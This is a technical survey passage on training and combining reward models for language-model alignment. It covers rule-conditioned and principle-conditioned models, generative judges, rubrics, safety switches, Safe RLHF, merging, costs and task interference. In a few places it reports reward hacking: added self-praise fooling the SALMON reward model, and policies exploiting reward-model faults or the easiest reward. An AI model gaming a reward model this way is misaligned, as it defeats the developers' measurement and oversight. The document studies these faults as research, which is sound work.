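Training labels don't have to be comparisons. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, trained Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that searches the web for evidence, to follow 23 rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". Each rater received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it and then marked whether it had. The researchers used these labels to train a single rule model that receives a dialogue $x$ and the text of a rule $d$ and predicts the word "Yes" if the chatbot broke the rule and "No" if it didn't. The loss is the ordinary one for predicting a word:

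$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p(t \mid d,x), \qquad t \in \{\text{Yes}, \text{No}\}.$$

The rule model is a version of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, with its lower 64 layers frozen and its upper 16 trained. The policy and the other reward models share the frozen layers, which saves memory. The rule model can also reuse work across rules for the same dialogue, so checking more rules takes relatively little extra computation.

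This loss fits a probability rather than a difference between two scores, so the output has no arbitrary constant added to it. If the model is well calibrated, a 0.9 means the same thing under every rule, and the scores can be combined directly. When Sparrow chooses among candidate answers, it multiplies a preference score by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the answer follows each rule. This penalizes a single violation only mildly, so an answer that breaks one rule can still win if its preference score is high enough. With 23 rules, an answer that has a 99 percent chance of breaking one of them and no chance of breaking the others keeps $0.01^{1/23}$, or 82 percent, of its preference score.

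Glaese and colleagues also tested whether the rule text helps, using 538 dialogues that raters had checked against the individual harm rules. One classifier received a dialogue with each rule in turn and took the highest predicted chance of a violation. The other received only the dialogue and learned to predict whether it broke any rule. They compared the classifiers by AUC, the chance that a dialogue with a violation scores higher than one without. The rule-conditioned classifier reached 0.85 and the general one 0.77. With half the training data, the general classifier fell to 0.69, while the rule-conditioned one reached 0.81, still above the general classifier trained on all the data.

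The rule text may not explain all of the conditioned classifier's lead over the general one. The general classifier was trained on one merged label per dialogue, while the conditioned one was trained on a label for each rule, and the two also had different output layers and training methods. The same dialogue often breaks one rule and follows another, which gives the conditioned classifier the examples it needs, where the label changes with the rule. The general classifier is closer to a pooled model than to one dedicated to a single rule. Glaese and colleagues did not report a test with a separate classifier for each rule, so the experiment does not show whether one conditioned model would beat a set of dedicated ones.

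Specific rules made the labels more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, raters' agreement was 0.53 on whether a dialogue broke any of the specific harm rules and 0.37 on whether it was harmful in general. Training a separate reward model for each task would benefit too, since the labellers can use the same rules.

### SALMON: labels that depend on the stated principles

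Sparrow's method needs human labels for every rule, whereas SALMON uses labels from a language model. Sun and colleagues took about 9,800 requests and had a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters write two answers to each. The same model then compared the answers under every principle on a list, using the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B". The researchers also wrote a negative version of each principle. To make a training example, they drew several principles at random, replaced some with their negative versions and labelled the pair of answers using the principle with the largest gap between the two probabilities.

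Suppose the gap between a detailed answer and a short one (detailed minus short) is −1.2 under the principle "suits a young child" and +2.0 under "complete enough for an exam". If an example contains both principles, the exam principle decides the label because its gap is larger, and the detailed answer is labeled as preferred. If the example contains the negative version of the exam principle instead, that gap becomes −2.0 and the short answer is labeled as preferred. The reward model receives the request, the answer and then the principles, and is trained through adapters with the conditioned Bradley-Terry loss.

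This makes flipped labels easy to produce, but the labels are crude. Gaps of −1.2, −1.1, −1.0 and +1.3 give the label to the detailed answer even though three of the four principles favour the short one. The rule also compares gaps across principles, although nothing ensures that they are on the same scale. The negative principles aren't always true opposites, either. The positive "Concise" principle requires the necessary information in few words, while its negative version requires the response to avoid answering the question at all, so a long-winded answer fits neither.

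Sun and colleagues tested the reward model on two sets of human choices from Anthropic, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. A third test added a sentence of self-praise to the helpfulness data to trick the model. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Reward model | Helpful | Harmless | Self-praise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMON, before training on principles | 71.8 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
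| SALMON with helpfulness principles | 72.1 | 64.1 | 17.3 |
| SALMON with safety principles | 59.2 | 71.2 | 15.0 |
| SALMON with principles against self-praise | 69.8 | 66.9 | 89.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, asked which answer is more helpful | 68.4 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| Fine-tuned model, asked which answer is more harmless | 67.2 | 54.3 | 19.1 |
| Llama 2 helpfulness model | 72.0 | 71.0 | – |
| Llama 2 safety model | 55.4 | 74.7 | – |

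Switching the principles from helpfulness to safety lowers accuracy on helpfulness by 13 points and raises accuracy on harmlessness by 7. But compared with the same model before it was trained on principles, the matching principles add only 0.3 points on helpfulness and 0.9 on harmlessness. This is probably because many of the requests, such as those for help with something dangerous, already make clear which standard applies.

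The conditioned model does as well as Meta's separate models for Llama 2 on helpfulness and 3.5 points worse on harmlessness. The comparison isn't controlled, because Meta trained its models on its own private data. The grading prompts did much worse on harmlessness, but that comparison isn't controlled either, because SALMON's reward model had first trained on 160,000 human choices from the same Anthropic dataset.

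Training on principles made the reward model much easier to fool with self-praise, lowering its accuracy on the self-praise test from 56.3 to about 16 percent. The model that produced its training labels scored about 20 percent on the same test, so the reward model may have learned this fault from those labels. Adding a sentence to the input saying that the response should not comment on itself raised accuracy to 89.8 percent with no further training. Researchers usually collect new comparisons when a policy starts to exploit a fault like this, but here they could change the input instead.

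### Constitutional AI: principles in the labels only

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an earlier method from Anthropic that also starts from a short list of principles and has a language model apply them to pairs of answers. These comparisons replace human labels about harm and train a preference model, which is another name for a reward model. As Sun and colleagues emphasise, that model's scores don't depend on any explicit principle. Its input is only the request and the answer, so the principles affect it only through the labels:

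$$\text{Constitutional AI: } r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) \qquad\qquad \text{SALMON: } r(d,x,y_w) - r(d,x,y_l).$$

In both cases, which answer counts as $y_w$ depends on a principle. If the list of principles contained both the teacher's standard and the examiner's, a Constitutional AI preference model would learn a blend of the two, as any pooled model does. This is less of a problem when all the principles concern harm and mostly agree. Changing a principle in Constitutional AI means relabelling the data and retraining the model, but a language model can do the relabelling, and *Constitutional AI* lists avoiding new human labels among its motivations. With SALMON, a developer can try a new principle by typing it in, but has to check that the model follows it.

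### Training a generative model to judge

A generative reward model already has room for the description in its input, beside the request and the two answers. Its output is a critique followed by a verdict. In supervised training, someone supplies a complete example of that output, $t_1,\dots,t_n$, and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid d,x,y_A,y_B,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

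Sparrow's rule model is close to the simplest case, in which the model outputs one word about one dialogue. A model that writes longer outputs learns to imitate critiques as well as verdicts, so it needs good critiques to learn from.

Reinforcement learning needs only the correct verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* describes the usual procedure, in which the model writes several judgements of the same pair and each earns a reward of 1 if its verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Training then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight judgements are correct, each correct one gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73, so training makes correct judgements more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all eight are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that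 pair. Google's FLAMe judges learned from supervised examples, and RewardAnything used reinforcement learning. In both kinds of training, a model that ignores the description does no better than chance on pairs whose labels flip when the description changes.

With only two possible verdicts, a model can easily be right for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared models' critiques with those that people had written for the same pairs. The critiques were flawed for 26 percent of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 percent of those from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge. A conditioned model's critique can therefore appear to apply the description when something else decided the verdict. To address this, the paper gives an extra reward when the verdict is correct and the critique's main points match those of the human critique. A second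 model learns to predict this reward for data without human critiques. Adding the extra reward raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6 to 63.4 percent.

The size comparison between scalar and generative models comes from the same benchmarks. Three scalar models with 8 billion parameters had averages of 65.7 to 68.7 percent, ahead of three trained generative models with 7 billion, which had averages of 57.6 to 63.4. The paper prints 64.8 for the best of these generative models, but that model's seven scores average 63.4. At 32 billion parameters, the generative models reached 70.1 to 73.0 percent, a gain of roughly 10 to 13 points. The only larger scalar model had 70 billion parameters and scored 71.8, just 3 points above the best small one.

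That result favours generative models for developers who can run a large judge and scalar models for those who can't. But the models came from different teams and had different base models and training data, and one 70-billion-parameter model isn't enough to show how scalar models improve with size. The comparison also doesn't show which kind of model follows a task description better, because it tests judging in general and the pairs in its formal setup include no description.

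### Letting a model write the rubric

In their survey of rubrics, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) classify rubrics by how finely they divide a judgement. A holistic rubric produces one overall grade, an analytic rubric produces a grade for each quality, and an atomic rubric produces a series of yes-or-no answers. For an answer about photosynthesis, "complete enough for an exam" is a holistic rubric. With an atomic version, the judge might check whether the answer names chlorophyll and whether it gives the balanced equation. The judge then has less to infer, but whoever writes the rubric has to know what a complete answer contains. A language model can do this writing as well as apply the rubric.

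*Open Rubric System* generates a new rubric for every pair of answers. The developer supplies a meta-rubric, a set of guidelines for writing criteria. An ordinary language model lists the important differences between the two answers, writes criteria $c_k$ with weights $w_k$ to address them, and gives each criterion a score $v_k$ from −2 to 2, where a positive number favours the first answer. The final score is a weighted average, calculated outside the model:

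$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

For the child's task, the criteria might be simple vocabulary with a weight of 5, accuracy with a weight of 3 and completeness with a weight of 2. If the short explanation scores 2, 0 and −1 on these, its total is $(10+0-2)/10 = 0.8$ and it wins. For the examiner, the meta-rubric would have to weight completeness more heavily.

The system uses human labels to refine the general meta-rubric, without changing the judge's weights. A separate model learns to propose edits that add, delete or rewrite criteria. The system measures each version's accuracy on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs and keeps the best versions. A developer can inspect and correct the resulting text, which isn't possible with a standard stored in a scalar model's weights.

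Writing the criteria after seeing the answers also has a drawback, since the standard can change from one pair to the next. The short explanation could beat the detailed one, the detailed one could beat a third, and the third could beat the short one. For policy training, the system avoids such cycles by comparing every answer to a request with the same reference answer, chosen at random from the policy's attempts. Each answer then gets a single score, but a different reference could produce different criteria and a different ranking.

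## How are separate reward models built and combined, and what do they cost?

A dedicated reward model has one target and no task description to misread, and a developer can measure its accuracy with test labels for a single task. If the exam model turns out to reward padding, the developer can retrain or replace it without changing the child model's scores. Each task can also have its own label type, loss and model size. These are strong advantages when a developer has a few stable standards and plenty of labels for each. But combining the scores is difficult, and the costs grow with the number of tasks.

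### Llama 2: a switch between two models

For *Llama 2*, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons, some about helpfulness and some about safety, with separate instructions for each. Labellers also recorded how much better their chosen answer was, and the loss takes this into account:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big).$$

The margin $m$ is larger for clearer preferences, so the model has to score the two answers further apart before the loss becomes small.

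The two training sets overlap. The helpfulness model was trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus samples of its safety comparisons and of public datasets. The safety model was trained on 90 percent safety data and 10 percent helpfulness data. The helpfulness data especially helped the safety model judge pairs in which both answers were safe, probably because a safety standard alone gives little reason to prefer either one.

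Meta tested each model on both tasks. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

| Test pairs | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, all pairs | 63.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness, "significantly better" pairs only | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Safety, all pairs | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Safety, "significantly better" pairs only | 89.9 | 94.3 |

The safety model does badly on helpfulness, but on safety it beats the helpfulness model by only 1.7 points. *Llama 2* argues that a single model would struggle because it would have to tell adversarial requests from ordinary ones as well as pick the better answer. These results don't test that argument, since neither model was trained on both tasks in full. If anything, the helpfulness model's high safety score suggests that one model could nearly match the separate models on both tasks.

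In policy training, a switch decides which score counts. With $R_s$ for the safety score and $R_h$ for the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the rule is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the request has a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \tilde R_c = \text{whiten}\big(\text{logit}(R_c)\big).$$

The safety tag marks requests that might draw out unsafe answers. The logit, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, converts the 0-to-1 score back to an unlimited scale, and whitening then shifts and rescales the results to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Meta found that this made training more stable and kept the scores in proportion to the KL penalty.

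Suppose an untagged request asks how to unblock a sink, and an answer has a helpfulness score of 0.90. If its safety score is 0.14, the rule uses 0.14, which has a logit of −1.8. If its safety score is 0.16, the rule uses 0.90, which has a logit of +2.2, so a 0.02 change in the safety score raises the logit by 4.0. A safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets −2.9, which ranks it below the answer that failed the safety check. The rule puts safety and helpfulness scores on the same scale, although they come from different models. Whitening can't correct this because it happens after the rule has chosen which score to use.

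Meta chose the threshold of 0.15 using its safety test set. In that set, 89 percent of the answers that scored below the threshold were unsafe, but 45 percent of the unsafe answers scored above it.

### Safe RLHF: a reward with a limit on cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use both scores for every answer. Their crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harm labels train a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers. If $y_w$ is the more harmful of two answers, and $s$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one, the cost model's loss is

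$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big).$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. This makes zero the border between safe and unsafe, which comparisons alone can't do because they depend only on the differences between scores.

The policy should earn as much reward as possible while its average cost, plus an adjustable constant, stays at or below zero. Training enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a weight on cost that changes as training proceeds:

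$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda J_C(\theta)\big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $J_R$ for its average reward and $J_C$ for its average cost including the constant. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, updates the multiplier with $\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\lambda_k J_C$. With $\lambda = 1$ and a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1, a cost of 0.5 raises $\lambda$ to 1.05, and a cost of −0.5 lowers it to 0.95. So $\lambda$, the weight on cost, rises while the policy is too harmful and falls once it is safe enough.

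Dai and colleagues compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 worked better, but not as well as the adjusted multiplier. Over three rounds of Safe RLHF, the share of harmful answers to the evaluation requests fell from 53.1 percent to 2.5 percent.

The Safe RLHF paper also tested ordinary RLHF with one overall preference label per pair. Crowdworkers agreed with one another on 61.7 percent of these labels, compared with 69.0 percent for helpfulness and 66.5 percent for safety. The resulting policy became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF. This is good evidence for asking labellers separate questions, but not necessarily for training separate models. Both sets of labels cover the same answers, and in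 some pairs the more helpful answer is the less harmless one, so the labels would be well suited to training a single conditioned model.

A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still give a very harmful answer. If nine answers have a cost of −1 each and the tenth has a cost of +5, the average is −0.4, which is within the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods that replace the average with a high-confidence guarantee or a condition on the whole distribution of costs. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty.

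### Scores with different spreads

The free constant doesn't matter when a developer adds scores together, but the spread of the scores does. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how consistently people choose one over the other. If examiners agree with one another more than teachers do, the exam model's scores will be further apart and will dominate the sum, even if the developer wants both standards to count equally. *Decomposer* (2026), which uses several rewards to train a model to turn music into programs, notes that the rewards with the highest variance can dominate regardless of the weights the developer intended.

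A common remedy is to rescale each model's scores before adding them. Suppose a textbook publisher compares three explanations of photosynthesis. The last column of the table shows the sums after each model's scores are rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Explanation | Child score | Exam score | Sum | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.5 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.28 |
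| Medium | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.52 |
| Detailed | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.24 |

The detailed explanation has the highest plain sum because the exam scores vary about four times as much as the child scores. After rescaling, the medium explanation has the highest total.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds this step into policy training. The usual method adds up the rewards and then rescales the totals within each group of answers, which loses information. In a group of two answers, totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and +0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, even though a total of 2 means the answer met both goals instead of one. Rescaling the rewards separately before adding them gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. In mathematics training with rewards for accuracy and short reasoning, this raised accuracy on AIME, a competition benchmark, by up to 6.3 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter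 model and 2.3 percent for a 4-billion-parameter one.

Rescaling can also magnify noise. If every explanation of photosynthesis is harmless and the safety scores differ only by hundredths, rescaling makes those differences count as much as the differences in helpfulness. Giving the rewards equal spreads also doesn't ensure that the policy improves on all of them. Liu and colleagues found that a policy often mainly optimizes the easiest reward, regardless of its weight. They recommend counting the easy reward only when the harder one reaches a threshold, much like Llama 2's safety switch.

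Developers sometimes give up on combining rewards and merge separately trained policies instead. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes training a company's in-house language model with different rewards for following instructions, calling software tools and general conversation. The developers tried rescaling one reward to the range of another and adjusting the mix of data. But joint training consistently made the policy worse at satisfying strict constraints, so they trained a policy for each reward and merged the policies' weights.

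### From a general model to specialists

Few tasks have enough labels to train a reward model from scratch. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) therefore fine-tuned a language model on general preferences, then fine-tuned separate copies for particular fields. They had ChatGPT answer each of 13,000 requests four times, as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk show host. For each field, they treated the answer from that field as better than the others. This gave 52,000 comparisons, and they used 5 percent of them as test data.

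The table shows the percentage of correct choices for LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model whose general training used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The last column gives results from a test on answers that GPT-4 had rated.

| Model | Its own field | Helpful | Harmless | Rated by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | – | 73.0 | 72.5 | 90.8 |
| Academic | 80.9 | 70.7 | 73.5 | 87.8 |
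| Business | 78.2 | 70.3 | 73.4 | 86.8 |
| Entertainment | 88.3 | 71.7 | 70.8 | 77.8 |
| Literature and art | 84.9 | 72.7 | 72.8 | 89.1 |

Accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness falls little, but the entertainment model loses 13 points on the answers rated by GPT-4. This loss matters if the model has to judge answers from outside its field, or if entertaining answers also have to be accurate. Adding two more datasets to the general training stage, one of them made up of GPT-4's ratings, prevented most of the loss, and no specialist lost more than 0.4 points on that test. These specialists averaged 82.2 percent accuracy in their own fields, compared with 83.1 percent for the models in the table.

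The general stage clearly helps. Without it, average accuracy on the specialists' own fields fell to 77.9 percent, and accuracy on helpfulness and harmlessness dropped to near chance. The specialist scores call for some caution because they rely on ChatGPT's role-play instead of real preferences. A model could score well by recognising a talk show host's style, whether or not the jokes are good.

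### Several models against one on the same base

Namgoong, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Domain Robust Lightweight Reward Models based on Router Mechanism*, trained small reward models on five preference datasets, starting from a 184-million-parameter language model. A single model trained on all five datasets averaged 69.5 percent accuracy, five separate models with a router averaged 70.0, and five adapters with a router averaged 69.8. The paper treats differences under 2 points as statistically similar. All three designs scored about 50 percent on one dataset and over 99 percent on another, so those two datasets don't help distinguish the designs. The experiment didn't include a single model prompted with task descriptions.

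Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) compare a conditioned model with dedicated ones built on the same base model in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*. Their 7-billion-parameter model rates answers to questions about images and videos, as well as generated images and videos, and an instruction in its input states the task. Because the joint model trains for longer, they also trained each dedicated model for the same number of steps by repeating its data.

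| Task | Dedicated | Dedicated, same number of steps | Conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images | 47.4 | 49.0 | 66.1 |
| Answers about videos | 74.2 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Generated images | 64.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Generated videos | 62.4 | 63.1 | 79.3 |

The conditioned model scores at least 5.9 points higher on every test, which seriously weakens the case for dedicated models when the tasks are related and labels are scarce. Repeating the data gave the dedicated models more training but no new examples, so the conditioned model still had more varied data. That is a real advantage of sharing one model, but it isn't evidence that the model uses the details of its instruction. Most of the task is already clear from whether the input contains an image or a video, and a caption or a question, and the four standards are unlikely to conflict. We therefore can't infer from this experiment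 what would happen with the child and exam standards.

### Routers, merged models and adapters

If a teacher wants the child's standard, the software can call the child model directly. A router is useful when nobody states the task, or when several models could do the same job. Wu and Lu (2025), in *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, take four general reward models with different strengths and train a small router to predict which one will judge a given pair correctly. The router keeps adjusting its choices during policy training. Only one reward model runs for each pair, whereas a majority vote needs all four.

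On new pairs from one of its training datasets, the router's choices gave the right verdict 90.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.4 percent for the best single model and 83.2 percent for a majority vote. On a different benchmark, the router scored 87.9 percent and the best single model 87.7. Both tests left out pairs that all four models got wrong. The router had apparently learned the models' strengths on familiar data, and little of that carried over to the other benchmark. Policies trained with the full system still scored slightly higher than those trained with the best single reward model, by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction following, and by 1.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

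Merging averages the weights of several models into one, so no router is needed, but the models usually must share an architecture. *DogeRM* (2024) merges a reward model with language models tuned for mathematics or code, which improved its judgments in those subjects. *Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) adds a text reward model's preferences to a model that can read images, using 400 examples to choose the merging settings. *UMM-RM* (2025) trains a reward model with several internal experts, then merges them so that a policy has fewer quirks to exploit.

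Merging works well for adding knowledge but poorly for keeping opposing standards apart. If the child and exam models differ only in the final linear layer, averaging their weights gives exactly the average of their scores, so the publisher again has a blend of the two standards. Adapters keep the standards apart and still save memory. In Namgoong and colleagues' experiment, the five adapters, their router and the shared model had 197 million weights in total, compared with 1.11 billion for the full models and their router. The adapter system was slower because it had to switch adapters between the router's decision and the scoring. *Compress then Serve* (2024) addresses how to serve thousands of adapters from one shared model with little overhead. Its experiments involved training 500 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model.

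### What ten tasks cost

For ten rating tasks and a base model with 8 billion parameters, ten separate reward models take up 160 GB at two bytes per weight, while one model prompted with task descriptions takes up 16 GB. Separate adapters can instead share one base model. A rank-16 adapter places two thin matrices beside each large weight matrix, which adds $16(m+n)$ weights for an $m$ by $n$ matrix. Over all the linear layers of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, this comes to about 42 million weights, or 84 MB, so ten adapters add 0.84 GB to the shared 16 GB.

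Some dedicated models can be smaller. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that smaller reward models from the same family matched an 8-billion-parameter one when used to train a policy for Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark. Ten 1-billion-parameter models would need only 20 GB.

Training several models does not take much more time than training one on the same data, because each example still passes through only one model. Namgoong and colleagues' five dedicated models took 4,929 seconds in total for one pass through their data, while a single model of similar size with internal experts took 5,010 seconds for all five datasets. The separate router that chooses among the dedicated models added 2,426 seconds, about half the time it took to train them.

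Labels can cost more than computing. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers earned between $7.02 and $9.09 an hour. If each comparison takes one minute, 10,000 comparisons cost roughly $1,200 to $1,500 in wages, and ten such datasets cost $12,000 to $15,000, before any quality checks. Expert labellers would cost far more. A conditioned model may need fewer labels per task if the tasks share useful knowledge, but every task still needs its own test set. At the same rates, 500 test comparisons cost about $60 to $75. Labelling costs also recur. Meta gathered new comparisons every week for *Llama 2* because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the policy's answers change.

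For scoring, the number of tokens matters more than the number of models in memory. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) explains that a standard scalar model needs one pass for each answer. Suppose a request and answer together have 400 tokens, a description has 50, and a generative model writes a 300-token critique. Judging this answer by all ten standards requires the following.

| Design | Weights in memory | Tokens for ten scores | To change one standard |
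|---|---|---|---|
| Ten dedicated scalar models | 160 GB | 4,000 read | Relabel and retrain one model |
| Ten adapters on a shared scalar model | 16.8 GB | 4,000 read | Relabel and retrain one adapter |
| Conditioned scalar model, description first | 16 GB | 4,500 read | Edit the text and test it |
| Conditioned scalar model, description last | 16 GB | 900 read | Edit the text and test it |
| Conditioned generative model, description last | 16 GB | 900 read, 3,000 written | Edit the text and test it |

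When the description comes last, the 400 tokens of the request and answer count only once. Language models generate text more slowly than they process it because they produce tokens one at a time. Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model took about one second to give a direct verdict and about three seconds with a brief rationale. The extra two seconds or so per answer would be noticeable to a developer who scores millions of answers during policy training.

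When standards change often, editing a task description is a quick way to update a conditioned model. The edit leaves the weights alone, so scores under the other nine descriptions stay the same. But if the model doesn't follow the new text and needs more training, that training can change its scores on all ten tasks, and the developer has to test all of them again. Retraining a dedicated model or an adapter takes longer than editing a description, but only one task needs new tests.

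## Do rating tasks help or harm one another inside one model?

When several rating tasks share one reward model, training on one task changes the weights used to score the others, which can improve or worsen their ratings. What the model learns about accuracy from the examiner's labels also helps it rate answers for a young child, but learning to reward detail makes those ratings worse. Researchers have measured large losses from sharing, large gains, and almost no change.

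A short calculation shows what decides between help and harm. Let $L_A$ and $L_B$ be the losses on two tasks, and let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be their gradients, the directions in weight space that raise each loss fastest. A small training step on task A moves the weights $\theta$ by $-\eta g_A$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The loss on task B then changes by about

$$L_B(\theta-\eta g_A)-L_B(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\, g_A\cdot g_B.$$

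If the dot product is positive, the step also lowers the loss on task B. If it is negative, the step raises that loss, which is interference.

Suppose a tiny reward model scores explanations of photosynthesis using one weight for accuracy and one for detail. A teacher's labels push these weights by +0.6 and −0.8, and an examiner's labels push them by +0.6 and +0.8. The dot product of these two updates is $0.36-0.64=-0.28$, so every step for the teacher makes the model worse for the examiner. A task description lets the model keep a separate detail weight for each task. The two sets of labels then share only the accuracy weight, and the dot product becomes +0.36, so training on either task improves the model on the other.

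The result would be the same if the input contained "task 1" and "task 2" instead of descriptions. Any text that distinguishes the tasks allows separate weights for each, so a benefit from adding descriptions doesn't prove that the model uses their meaning.

### Interference in a small pooled model

*DMoERM* reports interference between roleplay, chitchat and text creation conversations. Its author, Shanghaoran Quan, trained reward models on every combination of the three datasets and tested each model on all three tasks. The base model was a Qwen chat model with 1.8 billion parameters, and almost all the data were in Chinese. The figures are percentages of correct choices.

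| Training data | Roleplay | Chitchat | Text creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | 56.7 | 51.1 | 49.8 |
| Chitchat | 52.4 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| Text creation | 50.8 | 51.0 | 58.1 |
| Roleplay and chitchat | 54.2 | 52.6 | 50.2 |
| Roleplay and text creation | 53.3 | 50.9 | 55.6 |
| Chitchat and text creation | 51.7 | 52.5 | 56.4 |
| All three | 52.0 | 51.5 | 54.8 |

The model trained on all three datasets is less accurate than the dedicated model on every task, by 4.7, 2.8 and 3.3 points, even though its training data included all of the dedicated model's data. The accuracies are so close to chance that no single gap means much. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 50 percent would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. But the pattern is consistent. On every task, adding either of the other datasets lowers accuracy, and adding both lowers it further.

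None of these models received a task description, but that may not be the main reason for the losses. A request to play a character usually looks different from a request to write an advertisement, so a model could usually tell the tasks apart without one. A flexible enough model could then learn a separate standard for each, but a 1.8-billion-parameter model with a few thousand conversations of each kind apparently did not.

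However, the paper's main results suggest a much smaller loss. For these, Quan used a larger dataset that also includes factual questions, questions of opinion and a small group of other requests. According to a note on the results, the overall accuracy comes from training on all the data, which implies that each category's accuracy comes from a model trained only on that category. Weighted by the number of conversations, the category accuracies for an ordinary reward model average 58.3 percent, compared with 58.2 percent for the model trained on everything. The weights may not match the test set exactly, but an overall loss of 3 to 5 points would be hard to reconcile with these numbers.

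### What the router and experts contribute

To address this, Quan trains one expert for each of the five main categories and uses the router to choose between them. For each expert, Quan first trains a full reward model on 60 percent of the category's human labels, then adds five or six adapters that each learn to judge a single quality, such as empathy in roleplay. Baidu's Ernie Bot labels the data for these qualities. It compares every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and Quan keeps only the pairs on which both verdicts agree. Finally, a small network learns from the other 40 percent of the human labels how to combine the adapters' internal outputs into one score.

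The roleplay expert reached 56 percent accuracy after the first stage and 68 percent at the end. Each of its adapters reached 80 to 86 percent on the quality it rates, though this was measured against labels from Ernie Bot instead of people.

The table shows overall accuracy for three sizes of base model. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 62.3 percent when its prompt included a worked example, and two human annotators agreed 74 percent of the time on average.

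| Reward model | 1.8 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary model | 58.2 | 59.2 | 60.5 |
| Average of five ordinary models | 62.4 | 63.6 | 64.9 |
| Adapters for qualities, no router | 67.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 |
| Router and experts | 70.7 | 72.1 | 73.2 |

The full system beats the ordinary model by 12 to 13 points at every size, and removing the router lowers its score by only 3.6 or 3.7 points. That drop reflects more than pooling the tasks, because the version without a router also judges every category by the same five general qualities, such as logic and readability. When that version trains on each category separately, its scores average 67.7 percent at the smallest size, using the same weighting as before, compared with 67.0 when it trains on all the categories together. Pooling would then account for about 0.7 points of the drop, and the loss of tailored qualities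 for the other 3.

The adapters also need more labels and compute. To match the number of labels the other methods used, Quan trained the version without a router on one-sixth of the data. At the smallest model size, it still scored 64.1 percent, compared with 62.6 percent for the best ensemble. Training one expert took about 80 GPU-hours, eight times as many as training an ordinary reward model of the same size.

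Quan's main optimisation tests used only the roleplay expert, so they don't test the router. In best-of-n sampling, the policy wrote up to 60,000 answers to each request, and a larger reward model scored the winners. Those scores eventually fell with the competing ensembles but remained stable beyond 8,000 answers with the expert. The expert also did better in policy training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the last round of human comparisons, people preferred the expert's answers to the ensembles' about 87 percent of the time for best-of-n and 68 percent for PPO. Judging several qualities separately may therefore make a reward model harder to exploit, but these tests give no reason to keep roleplay and chitchat in separate models.

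### Larger models are less sensitive to the mix

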